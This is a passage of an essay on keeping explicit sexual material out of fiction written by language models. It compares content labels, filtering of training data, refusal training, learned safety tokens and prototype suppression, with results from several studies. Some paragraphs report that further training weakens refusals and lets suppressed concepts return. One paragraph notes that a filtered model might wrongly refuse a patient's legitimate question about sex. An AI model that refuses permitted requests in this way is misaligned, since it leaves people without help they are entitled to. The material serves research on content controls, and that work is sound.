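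In the earlier romance example, a sex scene had a 1% chance under General and a 20% chance under Mature. With γ = 1.5, steering away from Mature would reduce the 1% to about 0.2%, while ordinary amplification would reduce it to 0.4%.

Labels that have nothing to do with sex can still lead to explicit material. According to *Image Generation*, an unofficial guide to NovelAI's image models, the tag "amazing quality" comes with more explicit content. Park and colleagues noticed that the scores behind their quality tags varied between ratings. Something similar could happen with Erato's stars if explicit stories are more or less popular than mild ones. To prevent this, a developer could rank each story only against others with the same rating.

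Weighting the training data can have a similar side effect. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NovelAI image model trained on about 6 million tagged pictures. The model's developers gave pictures with rare tags more weight so that it would learn those tags better. This could help with rare freeform tags in fan fiction, but not if the rare tags are the explicit ones. If explicit stories made up 10% of the data and each counted three times, a model given no label would write as if 25% of stories were explicit.

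NovelAI's current image service makes more of these choices for the user. NovelAI's *Tagging* lists special tags for quality, appearance, year and dataset, but none for explicitness. The field for things to avoid has recommended presets that are on by default, according to NovelAI's *Undesired Content*. Users can also choose between two models, Curated and Full. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* says that Full was trained on a broader and less curated collection.

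### Keeping the label through post-training

Most of these image models are released to users who write tags. An assistant must first go through post-training, where the label may lose some of its effect. Ordinary training dialogues have no archive headers, so the model isn't trained to follow them while its parameters change for other purposes.

Rewards can also overpower the label. In a common form of post-training, the developer rewards answers that graders like and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

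P(text | label) after ∝ P(text | label) before × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the graders never see the label, the same story earns the same reward whatever its label was. Suppose they dislike sex scenes so much that training makes the odds of one 100 times lower. A 60% chance under the Explicit label then falls to about 1.5%, and the label becomes useless to people who want it. If they prefer racier stories instead, and the odds become five times higher, a 1% chance under General rises to nearly 5%. Showing graders the label and asking them to reward stories that match it would push the two ratings further apart.

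Later training doesn't simply erase what a model learned earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training weakened the effects of documents about good behaviour but did not remove them. Anima is a closer parallel, though it concerns picture quality. CircleStone Labs trained one version further on only good pictures, without quality tags. Users of that version no longer need those tags to get a good picture, but the numerical score tags can still push the style too far. Post-training on mild stories without headers might similarly make mild stories the default and leave the Explicit label with an unpredictable effect.

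Concepts that developers have suppressed in an image model can also re-emerge when someone trains it further, as *Safety Alignment Backfires* reports. The Danbooru pictures in its experiments contained no nudity, so a developer can't assume that harmless training data will leave the controls intact.

The most direct remedy is to keep using the labels. Cui and colleagues put their quality labels in the system message during finetuning, and Maini and colleagues included tagged examples when they taught their model to follow requests. For fiction, a developer could turn labelled stories into sample conversations, each containing a user's request, a label in the system message and the story as the answer. The requests should vary so that the model doesn't learn to treat the word "romance" as a label.

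Another remedy is to freeze the part of the model that processes the labels. CircleStone Labs tells people who adapt Anima not to train the component that processes the prompt, because training easily degrades it. Park and colleagues give similar advice about their text encoder unless the new dataset is large. An ordinary language model has no such component, but this remedy might be possible in one with a separate control channel, like Mancelle-3B. Either way, the developer should measure the leakage rate before and after post-training, and check that the Explicit label still produces explicit stories.

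### What current products allow

Company policy determines the highest label a product can set. In ChatGPT, that limit is still below Explicit. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed a mode that would let adults request erotica, and that the mode had no launch date.

OpenAI also sets a limit by age. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) describes as the default mode for users under 18. According to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), this mode tightens restrictions on explicit sexual content for users the company identifies as 13 to 17. Correct identification matters as much as the restrictions, because a mistake would give an adult tame stories or a teenager the adult limit.

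Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. They rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for children, partly because parents received no alerts when testers discussed suicide or self-harm, but it kept refusing explicit sexual role-play. OpenAI objected that the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The refusals show that a product can turn down a teenager who openly asks for explicit material, but they don't show how often such material appears in innocent stories or how often the same safeguards spoil a harmless romance.

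Meta is more permissive and defends explicit conversations between Muse and adults. A spokesperson told Wired in October that private chats differ from promotion on its social networks (林, 2026, *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*). According to Loupia, adult creators complain that Meta keeps restricting their Instagram accounts. The same passage may therefore be acceptable in a private chat but break the rules in a public post, so the software should set the label again if a user asks Muse to turn a conversation into a post.

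Muse permits explicit conversation for every adult, so only how it interprets the request can keep a conversation mild. In the test Cole described, Muse encouraged a boundary-pushing fan scenario instead of stopping it. A company that never allows erotica can simply set a mild label for everyone. It could also remove explicit material before training, as *AnimeAdapter* (2026) did with pictures rated questionable or explicit on Danbooru.

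## Removing explicit text from the data instead

The seventh premise, that labelling explicit text works better than removing it, faces the strongest opposition because removal would make most of the other premises unnecessary. If a model has never learned to write a sex scene, it hardly matters whether the software sets the wrong label or the user's request is ambiguous.

In the office romance example, a filter that deleted 99 of every 100 explicit romances before training would cut the chance of a sex scene after the two suggestive sentences from about 30% to about 1.6%. Without the filter, one romance in ten was explicit, so the odds of an explicit story started at 1:9. With it, they would start at 1:900, and the same two sentences would raise them only to 9:900. Most of the remaining 1.6% would come from occasional sex scenes in stories that don't count as explicit.

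Correcting a model after pretraining is a weaker substitute for filtering its pretraining data. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic text made a model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but the model could still produce it when prompted. They suggest that models may memorise toxic text, or that toxic examples may be especially hard to unlearn.

The older evidence on filtering before training also concerns toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Some filters removed documents that an automatic classifier scored as toxic, including profanity, sexually explicit text, insults and threats. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text. This supports removal, although the study doesn't report results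 for sex scenes separately.

### Filtering single tokens

The most impressive results for removal come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, but their own models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving related knowledge of biology.

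Most filters delete whole documents, but this one works on single tokens:

1. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Castillo and colleagues used to find control features, marks the medical tokens in a sample of documents.
2. A small classifier learns from these marks. It reads the text on both sides of a token, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer.
3. The classifier marks medical tokens throughout the pretraining data.
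4. The training procedure ignores the model's errors on the marked tokens, which is called loss masking. In a stricter version, called removal, it also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

Filtering whole documents could remove much more fan fiction than filtering tokens. A document filter would discard all twelve chapters of an office romance because of one explicit scene in chapter nine, whereas a token filter would discard only the scene.

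Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", but their scores in other subjects fell little or not at all.

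Restoring the missing medical knowledge would also have taken about 13 times as much medical text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to erase that knowledge.

#### Would this work for a style of writing?

A sex scene consists mostly of ordinary words, such as "hand", "breath" and "skin", which a model needs for other purposes. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the same words in harmless settings, whereas a model trained without medical text has seen few medical terms. A fiction model trained without explicit text could learn anatomy from medical pages and romance from mild stories, then combine them into a sex scene, though probably a clumsy one.

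A model could also learn from explicit text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. In their own experiments with filtering medical text, even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, although a stricter threshold partly compensated in larger models. Errors would probably be more common with explicit text, because its boundary is less clear than that of medical text.

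Preventing leakage is easier than what Rathi and Radford attempted. They wanted a model that couldn't answer medical questions. A model for mild fiction only has to be unlikely to continue an innocent story with a sex scene, and removing most sex scenes from the training data should achieve that, even if the model could still write one on request. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to "fuzzy" characteristics, but they didn't test this.

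Loss masking is a possible compromise between removal and labelling. The model would see an explicit scene as context without being trained to predict it, and would then be trained to predict the mild scene that follows. This would supply some of the missing examples of mild writing after explicit text. However, a model may still learn something about text it sees only as context, and in the medical experiment masking was easier to undo than removal.

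### What the model would lose

Removing explicit text mainly harms adults who want explicit stories, a common request in the ChatGPT conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied. The filtered models had little knowledge of bone cysts, and a model with as little knowledge of sex would serve these users badly.

*World Simulator* (2026), which describes an art project about AI video models, makes the broader criticism that it is ironic to celebrate a simulator of the world with "no sensual knowledge". It takes no position on whether models should include explicit content. A similar gap in a language model could affect even mild fiction, because a writer who ends a chapter at the bedroom door relies on the reader to know what happens next.

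Removing explicit text could also make a model worse at recognising what to avoid. Longpre and colleagues found that the models trained on the most heavily filtered data were the worst at identifying toxic text. The best were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the documents that were least toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) also reports that models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising it. These models wrote more toxic text at first, but later training and other controls reduced it more easily. Too much toxic data could weaken this advantage.

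Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. After training to refuse medical questions, models with token removal refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The filtered models apparently only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. But they were worse than an unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without sexual text might similarly identify a question as being about sex but fail to distinguish sex education from erotica, in which case it would refuse the patient asking about sex after a hip replacement.

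Filtering can also make a model slightly worse at unrelated tasks. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried removed 39% of the text and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. They suggest that the loss of data may be responsible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved performance by 1.7%.

The paper's results for books are more relevant to fiction. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in one of its datasets, and removing them reduced toxic output more than removing any other source. Removing books also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%, even though they were about 7% of the data. A filter for sex scenes alone would remove much less text and probably harm performance less.

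### What crude filters remove

Developers have often used lists of forbidden words to remove sexual material. C4, a widely used collection of web text, omits every page that contained a word from one such list, which included "sex". The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, health, law or politics. Of the identity terms the paper checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to lead to exclusion. In a sample, 22% of the pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. It may therefore have been reasonable to exclude most of those pages from a mild dataset, but the filter also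 removed discussions of same-sex marriage and dating.

A word list can affect other groups too. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied the same list to web pages collected in 2024, which removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The paper also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now rarely publish their filters in full, so it is hard to know how common these losses still are.

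Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared this list with three other filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison left out sentences that every filter had passed, so these percentages aren't shares of all such sentences on the web.

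Two students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the automatic systems disagreed on, so this figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

A modern classifier isn't necessarily fairer. Qwen3Guard, a language model built to detect unsafe text, flagged 68.3% of the transgender mentions in the same comparison and 43.6% of the cisgender ones.

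Labelling would keep the wrongly flagged text, but it wouldn't remove the bias. If a classifier often marked ordinary writing about transgender people as explicit, the model would learn to associate such writing with erotica. When writing under a General label, it might then avoid transgender characters. Developers should check the classifier's errors separately for text about different groups of people, whether they plan to delete the flagged text or label it.

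### Training on only the safest text

Maini and colleagues tested a much broader kind of removal. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models on different selections of it. They then trained each model further on school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, as in their test of the harmfulness tag.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
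|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the information but presented it differently. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. The moral education consisted of articles explaining why particular requests were harmful. Maini and colleagues think the model trained on only the safest text did badly because it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material.

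These results are a reason not to assume that cleaner data always makes a safer model, but they don't show that removing erotica increases unrequested erotica. A model could refuse every harmful request and still let innocent stories turn explicit. The requests also covered much more than sex, and the filter removed even mildly unsafe text, so the experiment is weak evidence about a filter aimed only at explicit scenes.

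The added refusal examples covered requests for sexual or adult content, so they would teach a model to refuse adults who want erotica. Rewriting, another of the additions, looks more useful for fiction. A developer could rewrite an explicit scene to keep the dialogue and plot consequences but leave out the graphic detail. This would preserve more of the story than deletion, but another model would have to do the rewriting. Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

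### Material that no label should unlock

Developers should delete sexual content involving minors before training, but archive labels would help them find only some of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy of the archive contains 1,000 stories with such content. Writers put the Underage Sex warning on 700 of them and choose not to warn on another 200. Deleting every story with the warning would leave 300 of the 1,000. Deleting adult-rated stories whose writers chose not to warn might remove most of the 200, along with many stories without such content. The other 100 would have misleading labels or no clear statement of a character's age, and only a reader or a classifier could find them.

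Losing innocent stories does little harm here, so the classifier should flag anything doubtful. The same threshold would do more harm outside fiction, where it could delete child-protection advice, court reports and survivors' accounts. Annotators working with Stranisci and colleagues said some sentences should be kept because they were first-person testimony, though those sentences concerned hate speech and discrimination.

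Deleting sexual material about children also can't guarantee that a model won't write it, because the model could combine what it has learned from explicit scenes about adults with what it has learned about children from other stories. This is a strong argument for removing all explicit text, and better labels don't solve the problem. A developer who keeps the adult material would need refusals and output checks that stay active under every label. Rathi and Radford recommend other safeguards even when data is removed, partly because people can supply the missing information in a prompt.

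### Controls added after pretraining

A developer could also leave the pretraining data unchanged and control the finished model, usually through refusal training. This suits direct requests for forbidden content, but it does little to keep explicit material out of the office romance, because the model should accept that request. Later training can also weaken refusals. After extra mathematics training, the ordinary model that Maini and colleagues trained complied with nearly four times as many harmful requests as before.

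#### Learned safety tokens

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) switches refusals on and off without changing the model. It trains a few special tokens for each of five subjects: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. A product puts the tokens for the subjects it wants to block in front of the user's request. It might block all five subjects for a child and none for an adult.

The training adjusts only these tokens. When a request concerns a blocked subject, the training rewards a standard refusal. For other requests, it keeps the model's predictions close to what they would be without the tokens, which discourages needless refusals.

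With five tokens per subject, two Llama models refused 99.3% to 100% of the requests they were supposed to block and wrongly refused 1.8% to 8.4% of other requests. Written instructions were much less reliable. The larger model refused 76.7% of the requests it was supposed to block when the instructions covered one subject, and 44.5% when they covered four.

The method would suit a product that has to block erotica for some users. But the test measured whether models refused requests, not whether they kept a story mild once they had agreed to write it. Similar tokens might help stop stories from drifting into explicit material if the training rewarded mild continuations instead of refusals, but Peng and colleagues didn't try this.

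#### Suppressing sexual patterns

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, came closer to measuring leakage because they scored the sexual content of a model's output. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model has an unusual final layer that bases each prediction partly on a few of 16,384 learned patterns, called prototypes, each of which makes certain words more likely. They used a list of sexual keywords to select 86 prototypes, then subtracted five times those prototypes' contribution from each prediction.

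Another language model scored 50,000 pairs of short texts, written with and without this change, from 0 to 2 for sexual content. With the change, the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154. The average score for writing quality, also out of 2, fell only slightly, from 1.010 to 1.003.

Little of the reduction came from removing explicit text. Only 555 of the original texts, or 1.1%, scored 2, which meant a concrete sexual situation, and none of these still scored 2 after the change. Most of the fall in the average came from 26,754 texts whose scores dropped from 1 to 0. A score of 1 covered restrained writing about sexuality, including clinical and policy discussion, so the method removed a lot of writing that a general assistant should be able to produce. Of the 17,170 texts that originally scored 0, about 12% had some sexual content after the change.

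The keyword search also had the same weakness as older word lists. One of the selected prototypes favoured words such as "woman", "transgender" and "lesbian", and another concerned sexual health. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their selections were false positives.

Their prompts were also designed to elicit explicit text. One began "The pornographic material showed", so a sexual continuation was more or less requested. In the printed examples, the changed model often avoided sex by switching to another subject, in one case portrait photography. A model for writing romance shouldn't do that. The method's main attraction is that a product could turn the suppression off for an adult who wanted erotica. However, the prototypes worked best when the model learned them from the start of pretraining, so this control would be hard to add to an existing model.

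### Comparing the three approaches

Nobody appears to have compared removal, labelling and later control on the same fiction model. The closest comparison is the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which labelling beat filtering, but that result depended only on the "good" label working.

A company could also offer two models, one trained without explicit text and another for adults. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous knowledge, with a filtered model for the public and a fuller one for trusted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without starting again. Users of the first model would get the protection that removing explicit text provides, but the company would have to maintain both models.

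In the table, a dagger (†) marks cells with no direct evidence from sexually explicit writing. These cells are based on reasoning or on experiments with other kinds of text.

| Approach | Leakage | Lost ability | Cost | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal before pretraining | Probably the lowest, if the filter finds nearly all explicit text † | Explicit fiction, and perhaps the ability to recognise it † | A classifier for the whole dataset, and more if another model rewrites the scenes † | Low, because adults who want erotica need another model or further training † |
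| Labelling in pretraining | Low if the label still works when the story so far conflicts with it † | Probably little † | Almost nothing for archive ratings, but a classifier for other text † | High, because one model can serve both kinds of user † |
| Control after pretraining | Few failures on open requests, but unknown for drift in stories † | Some innocent requests refused, and some frank writing about sex suppressed | Low for refusals and learned tokens, but high for prototypes, which need a new model | High for learned tokens and prototypes, which a product can switch on or off |
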